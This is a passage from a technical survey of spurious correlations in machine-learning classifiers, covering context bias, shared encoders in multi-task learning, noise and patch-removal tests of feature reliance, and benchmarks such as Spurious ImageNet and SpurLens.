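| Clock | building | 2.39 | 49.6 | 84.5 |
| Microwave | oven | 2.08 | 35.3 | 60.9 |
| Potted plant | vase | 1.99 | 37.2 | 50.0 |
| Toaster | ceiling | 3.70 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| **Average of all 20 pairs** | | | **24.5** | **66.2** |

The gap between the averages probably overstates the effect of losing the context. Average precision tends to be lower when few images have the label, and skis without a person are rare. Objects on their own may also look different. For example, Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without riders appear from a wider range of angles. The bias is less affected by how rare the label is, because it uses only images that contain the object. It can still be extreme, as with the baseball glove, which has a bias of 339 towards "person".

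These pairs do not show how common double roles are, because Singh and colleagues looked for context only among the 171 labels. Every context they found was therefore also a label. Not every context is spurious by the part-of-the-object definition, since one of the 20 pairs is "apple" with "fruit", and an apple is a fruit.

The same label can also be the biased label in one pair and the context in another. Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs with 85 labels for appearance, diet, habitat and behaviour. Seven labels play both roles in the top 20 pairs. For example, the classifier relies on "white" when it predicts "nocturnal", and on "ground" when it predicts "white". Some pairs form a longer chain, in which "bush" depends on "meat", "meat" on "fish", and "fish" on "timid".

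A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found similar gaps for most of the pairs, including four of the five shown here:

| Label | Context | Original: without / with context | Replication: without / with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | ground | 24.8 / 85.8 | 27.5 / 86.3 |
| Nocturnal | white | 13.3 / 71.2 | 12.0 / 55.5 |
| Fish | timid | 60.2 / 98.3 | 54.6 / 97.8 |
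| Meat | fish | 4.5 / 76.1 | 3.7 / 67.7 |
| Spots | long legs | 43.8 / 61.8 | 46.9 / 42.6 |

The exception is "spots", for which the gap slightly reversed. The animal data is also weaker evidence about visual features than the everyday scenes. Nobody can point to "timid" in a photograph. The classifier also learned all 85 labels from only 40 kinds of animal, so two labels can go together because a few species have both. Singh and colleagues also had to choose the pairs using the test images, which may exaggerate the gaps.

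The photographs of skis and people show that an object can be core for one label and spurious for another, and that a classifier's confidence in the second label can depend on it. The photographs do not show that the classifier uses the same neurons for both labels, but there is a hint that it does. Singh and colleagues compared the last-layer weights of each biased label with those of its context and found an average cosine similarity of 0.21, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they have no overall alignment. They give no figure for unrelated labels, so it is unclear whether 0.21 is unusually high.

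## How a shared representation lets one label's feature mislead another

A network that has to recognise volcanoes needs some way to detect mountains. All classes share the activations of the penultimate layer, so "Alpine ibex", "ski" and every other class can use the mountain feature too. Training gives the feature a positive weight for any class where this lowers the loss, whether or not a mountain is part of the class object.

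### How a weight grows

The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. With this loss, the effect of one photograph on one weight has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{kj}} = \big(p_k(x) - \mathbf{1}[y=k]\big)\, r_j(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if the photograph's label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weight against this derivative. An ibex photograph therefore raises the "ibex" weight of every feature active in it, and a photograph with any other label lowers the "ibex" weight of every feature active in that photograph.

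These changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose the mountain feature has an activation of 2 in both an ibex photograph and a volcano photograph. Suppose also that the network gives "ibex" a probability of 0.7 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The ibex photograph then raises the mountain's weight for "ibex" by 0.6 times the step size, while the volcano photograph lowers it by only 0.02 times the step size. It would take 30 such volcano photographs to cancel the effect of one ibex photograph. The volcano photographs have little effect because other features, such as a crater, have already made "ibex" unlikely.

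The network could also learn a mountain feature from the ibex photographs alone, just as bird feeders mislead classifiers about hummingbirds although "bird feeder" is not one of the 1,000 classes. But when another label requires the feature, the network has already learned it, and networks can favor features that are easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compared features that predict the label well with features that are more "available", meaning easier to extract from the input. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make a network rely too much on the more available feature.

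### Two labels with a common cause

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem in multi-task learning, where one network predicts several labels for the same input. The tasks share an encoder, which turns the input into features, and each task has its own predictor, which uses those features. Hu and colleagues assume that underlying factors, such as an object's shape or its background, generate the input, and that each label is causally related to only some of them. The encoder has to represent the factors for every task, so each predictor also receives factors that matter only for other tasks. In their example, a network that recognises both cows and scenes needs the background to identify the scene, but may then also use it to predict whether there is a cow.

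In ordinary training, a confounder (a hidden common cause) can link an irrelevant factor to a label. Hu and colleagues add a second kind that links the labels to each other. They state in Proposition 1 that if two labels are correlated, the best possible predictor of one label uses the other label's factor.

A small version of their model shows how large the effect can be. Let $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ be two labels that are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that agree with probability $m$. Each label has its own factor, $F_a$ or $F_b$, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean equal to the label. A predictor of $Y_a$ sees both factors. They are independent once $Y_a$ is known, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds are a sum of two terms:

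$$\ln\frac{P(Y_a=+1\mid F_a,F_b)}{P(Y_a=-1\mid F_a,F_b)} = \ln\frac{P(F_a\mid Y_a=+1)}{P(F_a\mid Y_a=-1)} + \ln\frac{P(F_b\mid Y_a=+1)}{P(F_b\mid Y_a=-1)}$$

The normal density of $F_a$ is proportional to $e^{-(F_a-Y_a)^2/2}$. The squared terms cancel in the ratio, which leaves $2F_a$. For the second term, $Y_b$ is unknown, so one averages over its two values. If $Y_a=+1$, then $Y_b$ is $+1$ with probability $m$ and $-1$ with probability $1-m$. If $Y_a=-1$, the probabilities swap. The result is

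$$\text{log-odds} = 2F_a + \ln\frac{m\,e^{F_b} + (1-m)\,e^{-F_b}}{(1-m)\,e^{F_b} + m\,e^{-F_b}}$$

(The corresponding formula in the paper has a fraction upside down, which reverses the sign but does not affect the proposition.)

With $m = 0.9$, the irrelevant factor $F_b = 1$ adds about 1.42 to the log-odds, compared with 2 from the relevant factor $F_a = 1$. At $m = 0.5$ it adds nothing, and at $m = 0.1$ it subtracts 1.42. A predictor trained at $m = 0.9$ will therefore give $F_b$ a weight with the wrong sign for data with $m = 0.1$. The table shows the accuracy of two predictors of $Y_a$, one that uses only $F_a$ and one that combines both factors optimally for $m = 0.9$.

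| How often the labels agree in new data | Uses $F_a$ only | Best for $m = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 89% |
| 50% | 84% | 78% |
| 10% | 84% | 68% |

Using the irrelevant factor helps as long as the labels agree in more than about 72% of cases, so a model that uses it would perform better on a test set with the same correlation as the training set.

The second part of Proposition 1 covers uncorrelated labels. With unlimited data, the best predictor ignores $F_b$, but in a limited training set $F_b$ will correlate with $Y_a$ by chance, so the trained predictor will give it some weight.

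The derivation does not depend on how many tasks the network learns. $F_b$ would help a network trained only on $Y_a$ just as much, if the network extracted it from the input. Hu and colleagues argue that such a network can discard $F_b$, as long as no confounder links $F_b$ to $Y_a$. But if the labels are correlated, $F_b$ correlates with $Y_a$ in the single-task data too. Any extra harm from multi-task training must come from the encoder, which has to extract $F_b$ for the other task.

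### Training on one task or several

Hu and colleagues tested for this extra harm on two synthetic data sets. Multi-SEM follows the two-label model, and the labels agree at different rates in the training and test data. In Multi-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to name the left digit and the right digit. Pairs of digits that occur in training never occur in the test data. If a 3 on the left never appears with a 5 on the right in training, the network can learn to treat the 3 as evidence against a 5, which misleads it on the test data.

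To measure reliance on irrelevant factors, they calculated how strongly the output for the correct label responds to a small change in each factor. The spurious score is the irrelevant factors' share of the total response:

$$\rho_{\text{spur}} = \frac{\sum_{F \text{ irrelevant}} \text{Grad}(F)}{\sum_{\text{all } F} \text{Grad}(F)}$$

where $\text{Grad}(F)$ is the average absolute gradient of the output with respect to $F$.

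| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, multi-task | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

The multi-task networks fit the training data slightly better than the single-task networks but did worse on new data, so difficulty in training them does not explain their lower accuracy. Their spurious scores were also higher, nearly double on Multi-SEM. The single-task scores were still well above zero, which is consistent with a network picking up an irrelevant factor without a second task. The drops in accuracy were modest. On Multi-MNIST, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points, and the paper reports a spread of about two points around each accuracy.

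Hu and colleagues also increased the number of tasks from two to eight. The gap in validation accuracy between single-task and multi-task training grew from 2.8 to 7.8 points, and the multi-task spurious score rose from 0.328 to 0.594. Part of the rise in the score comes from how it is calculated. If each task has one factor, a network that relies equally on all of them scores 0.5 with two tasks and 0.875 with eight. The paper attributes these results to Multi-SEM, but the two-task figures are identical to those for Multi-MNIST, so the source of the data is somewhat uncertain.

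Hu and colleagues found a possible real example in a network that predicts film ratings by genre. One part of its encoder improved predictions for children's films in the training data but made them worse in the validation data. This part responded to title words such as "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest that some children's titles contain the word "club", which often occurs with those words in the titles of crime and war films.

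However, sharing an encoder does not always hurt. On three real-scene datasets, Hu and colleagues found that single-task networks did worse than ordinary multi-task networks, by 2.4%, 2.5% and 12.2%, even though the test images came from different cities, buildings or types of scene from those in training. The tasks included estimating depth and outlining objects, which plausibly need many of the same features.

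Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, found that adding a second task, reconstructing hidden parts of the input, can even reduce reliance on spurious features. Accuracy on the worst-performing group, which is often the one where the usual correlation fails, rose from 51.6% to 58.3% on online comments but stayed at 80.1% on bird photographs. The improvement was more consistent when they also limited the activations of the shared layer. They attribute this to the layer's limited capacity, which forces it to favour features that serve both tasks. If so, a second task should help when it needs the first task's core features and hurt when it needs features that are spurious for the first.

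*CORE-MTL* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also attributes harm between tasks to irrelevant factors in the shared encoder. It proves, for a simple linear model, that rebalancing the tasks' influence on training cannot remove the error while the encoder mixes relevant and irrelevant factors. But its method uses the same split for every task, separating useful content from nuisances such as background and lighting. The pasture in the cow example fits neither group, because the scene task needs it and the cow task does not.

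### When a network encodes a feature but does not rely on it

A feature in the shared representation does harm only if the predictor uses it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, using networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age, and varied its effect on training so that the encoder held more or less information about age. They then checked whether error rates differed more between ages in networks that encoded age more strongly.

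| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sample | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Balanced sample | removed | 0.116 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with more information about age were less fair. The relationship was strong when age predicted the diagnosis and disappeared when age did not, much as $F_b$ adds nothing at $m = 0.5$. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased sample and by 1.6% after training on the balanced one.

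### Labels that exclude each other

An ordinary image classifier also shares one encoder between all its classes, but the multi-task results apply to it only loosely. In the two-label model, both labels can be true of the same input, but ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. A photograph of an ibex on a mountain is labeled "Alpine ibex" and never also "alp", so no confounder can make the two labels occur together. The mountain correlates with the ibex label because ibexes live on mountains. Training on this photograph lowers the mountain feature's weight for "alp", because "alp" is the wrong answer.

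ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when the photograph shows several of its classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that more than 75% of the images with a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would reach only about 30% accuracy on "desktop computer". On classes that often appear together, the best networks did better than such a model, so they must have learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

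Photographs with several labels fit the theory more closely. In the collection of everyday scenes that Singh and colleagues studied, a picture of a skier is labeled both "skis" and "person". *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training* (2024) found that networks learn such pairings through their shared features even when training treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Learning these pairings helped networks recognize objects that often appear together, but also led them to predict objects that were absent.

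### Two forms of the error

Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways in which a spurious feature can produce a wrong label in ImageNet. In one, *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts a class for images that contain the feature but no object of that class. For example, it may label a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it. Neuhaus and colleagues showed ten photographs without a hummingbird that four networks all labelled "hummingbird", but they had chosen these photographs because the networks agreed. When they collected ten feeder photographs without using a network to filter them, their robust network labelled six "hummingbird".

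An ordinary test can easily miss a class extension. ImageNet's test photographs are meant to show an object from one of the 1,000 classes, so they should not include a picture of a feeder alone.

The second form is a *spurious shared feature*, which occurs with two classes, $k$ and $l$, but is more common in the training images of $k$. The classifier then predicts $k$ for images of $l$ that contain the feature. Neuhaus and colleagues give the example of water jets, which appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. As a result, classifiers label many fountains that have a water jet as fireboats. This error can show up in an ordinary test because the test set contains fountains.

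Suppose a jet of water appears in 60% of fireboat photographs and 20% of fountain photographs (invented figures). Seeing a jet then triples the odds of "fireboat" against "fountain", which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds. If the rest of the picture favours "fountain" by less than 1.1, the jet changes the answer to "fireboat".

One feature can cause both errors. In the training data, feeders appear only with hummingbirds, but parts of a feeder look like flowers, which also appear in pictures of bees. Neuhaus and colleagues found that networks labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes and no hummingbird was present.

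### Is a water jet part of a fountain?

Neuhaus and colleagues call the jet spurious for both classes, but this is doubtful under Singla and Feizi's definition, in which a core feature is always part of the object. Dictionary definitions of a fountain usually mention a jet or flow of water. Crowd workers shown a heatmap over the jet would probably say the heatmap was on the main object.

The word "always" makes the jet of water hard to classify, because a fountain turned off for the winter is still a fountain. Its jet is absent, whereas a dog's legs still exist when they are out of view. If "fountain" means the stone or metal structure, the jet is something the structure produces, like the vase on a potter's wheel, which Singla and Feizi count as spurious. If it means a working fountain, the jet is core. The second meaning seems closer to what people expect to see in a picture of a fountain.

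The answer is clearer for "fireboat". The boat pumps the water, but the jet is not part of the boat and is absent when the boat is not spraying. On the second reading, then, the jet has the same double role as the mountain, and the mislabeled photographs come from the class for which the jet is core.

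## How much each class depends on its spurious features

A positive weight for the water jet means that the jet raises the fireboat score, but how often it determines the prediction also depends on the rest of the image. Researchers have therefore tested classifiers directly by adding noise to parts of an image, collecting photographs that show a feature without the object, and comparing activations in correct and wrong predictions.

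### Adding noise to part of an image

If a network does not use a region of an image, noise in that region should not change its answer. Singla and Feizi use this idea to test an ordinary ResNet-50. They take an image $x$ and the mask $m$ that marks a feature in it, and compute

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ contains one random number from a standard normal distribution for each colour value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The noise has its full strength $\sigma$ where the mask is 1 and is zero where the mask is 0. Singla and Feizi mostly use $\sigma = 0.25$, which typically shifts a colour value by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. This makes the picture grainy but leaves its content recognisable.

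They preferred noise to blacking out the region because the network never saw black patches in training, so a black patch might lower accuracy just by making the picture look strange.

The clearest result is for drakes, which the network labels correctly 95.4% of the time. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any one core region, such as the bird's head.

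Other classes show the same pattern as drakes. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise over one of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise over one of the core regions. This criterion is lenient, because a class qualifies even if another of its core regions matters more than all the spurious ones. Larger regions also receive more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi found similar results when they made the totals roughly equal.

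To score a whole class, they combine its masks. Let $D_k$ be the images of class $k$ that have at least one spurious mask, $s_x$ the combined spurious mask for image $x$, and $h$ the network's predicted label. The core accuracy of the class is

$$\text{acc}^{\text{core}}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x \in D_k} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x + \sigma\,(z \odot s_x)) = k\big]$$

Spurious accuracy is calculated the same way as core accuracy, but with core masks and only on the images that have them. Each measure is named for the features that the noise leaves intact. A network that relies on core features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

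Two classes with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. The network labels every test image of an ostrich and of a triumphal arch correctly, but with $\sigma = 2$ its core accuracy is about 40% for the arch and almost zero for the ostrich. But noise this strong is a crude test, because some of it may have covered the ostrich itself. A pixel with a mask value of only 0.125 receives as much noise as the centre of the region does at $\sigma = 0.25$.

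Singla and Feizi also compared four ordinary networks and found that adding noise to core regions reduced accuracy about as much as adding it to spurious regions. They concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

### Why the measure changed in 2022

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later pointed out that the two accuracies came from different images. Only 357 classes have a spurious mask, while 985 have a core mask, so a difference between the accuracies could come from the choice of classes. The spurious masks were also less reliable and often covered part of the object.

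In the revised version, both accuracies use the same images, which are all those with a core mask. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi enlarge each mask by 30 pixels in every direction, because the original often missed part of the object. They treat everything outside the enlarged mask as the spurious region.

This makes the two accuracies comparable but changes what they measure. The region outside the mask contains the mountain behind the ibex, but also any unrelated rock or tree. The revised measure therefore captures how much a class depends on its surroundings in general, not on one particular feature. It also leaves out the 15 classes for which all five features were spurious, such as "space bar", because they have no core mask. These may be the classes that depend most on spurious features.

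Another problem is that some networks tolerate noise anywhere. Both of their accuracies stay high, which leaves little room for a gap between them. Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS) corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{\text{acc}^{\text{core}} - \text{acc}^{\text{spur}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{\text{acc}^{\text{core}} + \text{acc}^{\text{spur}}}{2}$$

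For example, the transformer DeiT-B has a core accuracy of 94.6% and a spurious accuracy of 91.6%. The average is 93.1%, so the gap could be at most 13.8 points. The actual gap is 3.0 points, which gives an RCS of 0.22. A score of 1 means the gap is as large as it could be, and 0 means noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions.

### Convolutional networks and transformers in 2022

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi calculated the RCS of 42 networks, six of which are shown in the table. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, apply small filters across the image, while transformers divide the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which suggests that the transformers of the time relied more on the surroundings.

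| Network | Type | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B/16 | transformer | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| ViT-T/16 | transformer | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | transformer | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | convolutional | 87.0% | 80.8% | 60.8% | 0.34 |
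| DINO ViT-S/16 | transformer | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 0.34 |

The design may not be the cause of the difference, since the two DINO networks learned their features by the same label-free method and have equal scores. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi suggest that the heavy data augmentation common in training transformers might matter, because distorting training images can damage the object itself. Adversarial training also lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so the robust networks that are useful for finding spurious features seem to depend on them more than ordinary networks do.

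The accuracies in the table are unusually high because the test photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Most of the 42 networks had already trained on them, and their scores on new photographs could differ.

### Removing patches instead of adding noise

Transformers allow a cleaner test because they can process an image with some of its patches missing. Nothing has to fill the gaps, so the network cannot react to a replacement. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to test three ViT-B/16 networks, which divide an image into 196 patches. One network was trained on labels, and the other two learned their features without labels, using DINO and MAE.

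Kang and colleagues removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. Their score is the largest fall from removing a patch outside the object's bounding box, divided by the largest fall from removing one inside it. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

The table gives average scores for images that all three networks labelled correctly.

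| Class | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |
| All classes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

In most images the object mattered more than its surroundings, but the same three classes depended most on spurious features in all three networks. The result for "space bar" agrees with the crowd workers, who judged all five of its features spurious, although the two methods have little in common. The large difference between DINO and MAE also supports the idea that training matters as well as design.

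Kang and colleagues warn that a patch outside the box is not always spurious. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, for example, the box covers only a few plants. "Alp" is among the ten highest-scoring classes for two of the networks, even though mountains are a core feature of that class, perhaps because the boxes leave out some of the scenery. Removing single patches can also miss a cue that fills the background. If any patch of water is enough to suggest a drake, removing one makes little difference.

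Another test uses ImageNet-W, a copy of ImageNet's test set with a watermark on every photograph. The watermark lowers accuracy overall but raises it for the class "carton", because many cartons in the training data have similar writing on them. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) calls this rise the "Carton Gap" and reduces it by changing how image patches influence each other in a transformer.

### Photographs of the feature alone

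Neuhaus and colleagues criticise tests that alter images because accurate masks are expensive and noise tests like those of Singla and Feizi depend on heatmaps that may be wrong. Blacking out an object leaves its outline visible, while blacking out a box around it can hide much of the scene. These tests also do not show that a spurious feature is harmful. For example, adding noise over the water makes the network miss drakes, but this does not show that the network would label an empty pond "drake".

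Spurious ImageNet is a collection of 7,500 real photographs covering one spurious feature for each of 100 classes. Each class has 75 photographs that show the feature but not the object. Two people checked each photograph, and it was included only if at least two of four networks mistakenly labeled it as that class.

The scores in the earlier comparison of ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k come from this collection. A network scores 1 if it always gives the class a higher probability for photographs of the object than for photographs of the feature alone. Averaged over the 100 classes, the results include:

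| Network | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | LAION-2B, then 1k | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then 1k | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 88.6% | 0.921 |

Pre-training on more data helps. ConvNeXt-L improves from 0.803 to 0.879 with LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. But it reaches 0.910 with the much smaller ImageNet-21k, so the amount of data is not the only factor. VOLO-D5 scores 0.882 without any extra data. These scores are averages, and the classes differ widely. "Flagpole" and "bookshop" remain strongly affected even after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

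The score measures how well a network ranks photographs, not how often it mislabels them. Suppose a network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.99 for every hummingbird and 0.90 for every empty feeder. Its score is a perfect 1, yet it labels every feeder "hummingbird". The photographs are also hard cases, because the collection includes only those that networks failed on. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four networks used to select them, which may have lowered its score.

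### Models that answer questions about images

*SpurLens* applies the idea of separating object and feature to five vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. It uses the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet and tests a list of possible cues for each class. For each cue, an object detector finds the 50 photographs in which it is most evident and the 50 in which it is least evident, and each model is asked whether the object is present. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

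| Model | Object present: with / without cue | Object absent: with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% / 91.7% | 12.1% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% / 83.3% | 18.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.6% / 72.9% | 9.0% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% / 77.3% | 18.4% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% / 83.8% | 5.2% / 0.2% |

The cue helped models find objects that were present, but it also made them much more likely to report absent ones. The size of the effect varied widely between classes. Naming the misleading cue in the question did not reliably help.

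These figures are for the worst cue in each class, because *SpurLens* selects the cue with the largest effect for each model. The figures therefore do not rank the models fairly. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched the web for photographs that lead three other models to report an object that is not there. They first generated images in which a model reported the object but an object detector did not find it, and then looked for similar real photographs. For 380 kinds of object, they found about 950,000 photographs in more than 19,000 groups. Bare mountainsides, for example, made a model report a ptarmigan, a bird that lives in the mountains. Other cues were harder to anticipate, such as beads for "leopard". Because the search looked for failures,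 these numbers do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Other recent tests point the same way:

- *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that 15 large vision-language models often relied on the 124 misleading patterns it collected. Training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not yet seen, but lowered their overall performance.
- *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed the object in question from the image and found that models often still confidently said it was there.
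- *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) asks 40 models about absent objects whose usual companions are present. It varies the share of such misleading questions, because a model that relies on context can look good when they are rare.

### Removing a pattern from a text

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava ask the same question about text classifiers. They define a spurious correlation only in terms of the data, as a label paired with an attribute that makes the label more or less likely. To test whether a classifier uses the attribute, they have one language model edit it out of the text while keeping the meaning, and another check the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls clearly, they count the attribute as used.

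UNMASK tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. It found ten attributes that correlate with a label, such as many shared words, which correlate with "implies", and negation, which correlates with "contradicts". BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Three of the four that RoBERTa ignored were cues for "contradicts" that BERT used, so two models trained on the same data can differ in which labels they use shortcuts for.

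The models did not always use attributes that correlated strongly with a label. For example, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither model relied on this pattern.

On film reviews labelled by sentiment, UNMASK tested 13 words and phrases that correlate with a label and found that BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about words that express sentiment. BERT may still use such words, because an edit that preserves the sentiment must leave or add other words that express it, and these can support the same prediction.

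The edits can change more than the intended attribute, and UNMASK often removes several attributes at once. The measured effect is therefore an upper bound on what each attribute contributes.

UNMASK also helps correct a classifier. In online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, several of the attributes it found were mentions of particular groups of people. Ravuru and Srivastava used the attributes to build balanced training data and retrained BERT's last layer on it. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

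### How many errors come from spurious features?

The tests so far use altered or specially chosen inputs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts the ordinary test errors of 962 classifiers by cause. It lists 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear together in photographs. If a network wrongly predicts one class of a pair and the other is in the picture, the paper attributes the error to a spurious correlation, unless a less serious explanation fits. For example, one network labelled a ski mask in front of mountains as "ski", although the photograph showed no skis.

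Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the best networks' errors on human-made objects. This share was higher in more accurate networks, whereas for animals and other organisms it was smaller and roughly constant. The higher share in more accurate networks may only reflect fewer errors of other kinds.

The estimate is rough. Experts had sorted 378 errors of one large transformer by hand and attributed 52 to spurious correlations. The automatic method attributed 31, and only seven errors were on both lists. The method also cannot detect a cue that is not itself an ImageNet class, such as a bird feeder, and it does not count cases where a network misses an object because its usual surroundings are absent.

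### When a spurious feature helps

Spurious features can also lead to correct predictions. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi looked for both effects in the robust ResNet-50, using its activations instead of noise. For each class $k$, they compared photographs of the class that the network labelled $k$ with photographs of other classes that it wrongly labelled $k$. If $c$ is the average activation of the core features in the correct predictions and $m$ the average in the wrong ones, the relative difference is

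$$\frac{m - c}{\max(m,\, c)}$$

A positive value means that the features were more active in the wrong predictions. They did the same calculation for the spurious features.

The analysis covered 324 classes with at least one feature of each kind. (The paper's other counts imply 342, so two digits may have swapped places.) The two kinds of feature moved in opposite directions in 101 classes:

| Classes | Core features in wrong predictions | Spurious features in wrong predictions | Likely role of the spurious features |
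|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | less active | more active | caused the wrong predictions |
| 17 | more active | less active | corrected misleading core features |

Spurious features thus did harm in 84 of these 101 classes, or 83%, though the paper gives 85%. In the other 223 classes, both kinds of feature moved in the same direction or did not change, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Even for the 101 classes, the comparison shows only which features were active, not what would have happened without them.

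One of the paper's examples of a harmful spurious feature is a cloudy sky, which apparently led the network to label a fireboat "airship". Its example of a helpful one is the flame in a photograph of a burning match, where most of the stick is outside the frame. The core features were weak, but the flame was a strong enough cue for the network to answer "matchstick" correctly. Lighters have flames too, but a flame still rules out most of the 1,000 classes.

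Singla, Moayeri and Feizi therefore warn that removing spurious features completely "may have unintended consequences", and recommend examining their role separately for each class.

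## What happens when a feature is removed for every label

Global removal makes a feature unavailable to a classifier for all its classes. This is appealing because nobody has to work out which classes misuse the feature. A classifier that cannot detect mountains cannot use them as evidence for "ibex", but it also cannot use them to recognise volcanoes. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of stripes. A network may learn to use the stripes on hurdles as a shortcut for recognising horses, but it needs stripes to tell zebras from horses.

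This loss occurs because the feature misleads for one label but is essential for another, and it would occur even if removing the feature affected nothing else. Removal can also lower accuracy when the feature isn't core for any label, because removal changes what the network learns from limited data. More data can fix this second problem but not the first.

### Ways to remove a feature

The most direct way to remove a feature is to change the input. For example, Khani and Liang replaced words such as "gay" and "Chinese" in online comments with a placeholder. In a photograph, the background can be masked or cut away, which requires knowing where the feature is. Data augmentation can have a similar effect by varying the feature at random during training.

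Another way is to change the activations in the penultimate layer. Let $r$ be the list of activations for an image, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction in which the activations move when a mountain appears. A projection subtracts the part of $r$ that lies along $v$:

$$r' = (I-P)\,r, \qquad P = v v^\top$$

If a single neuron represents the mountain, $v$ is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others, and the projection sets that neuron's activation to zero. This has the same effect as deleting the mountain column from the table of weights, which removes the mountain's contribution to both "volcano" and "Alpine ibex".

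A network can also learn the transformation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, start from a trained network and look for examples whose activations lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. They treat these as the minority in which the usual correlation fails. For each class, they average the minority and the majority with equal weight, which estimates what the class would look like without the correlation. They then learn a scale $w_j$ and an offset $b_j$ for each neuron $j$,

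$$t(r)_j = w_j\,(r_j - b_j) + b_j$$

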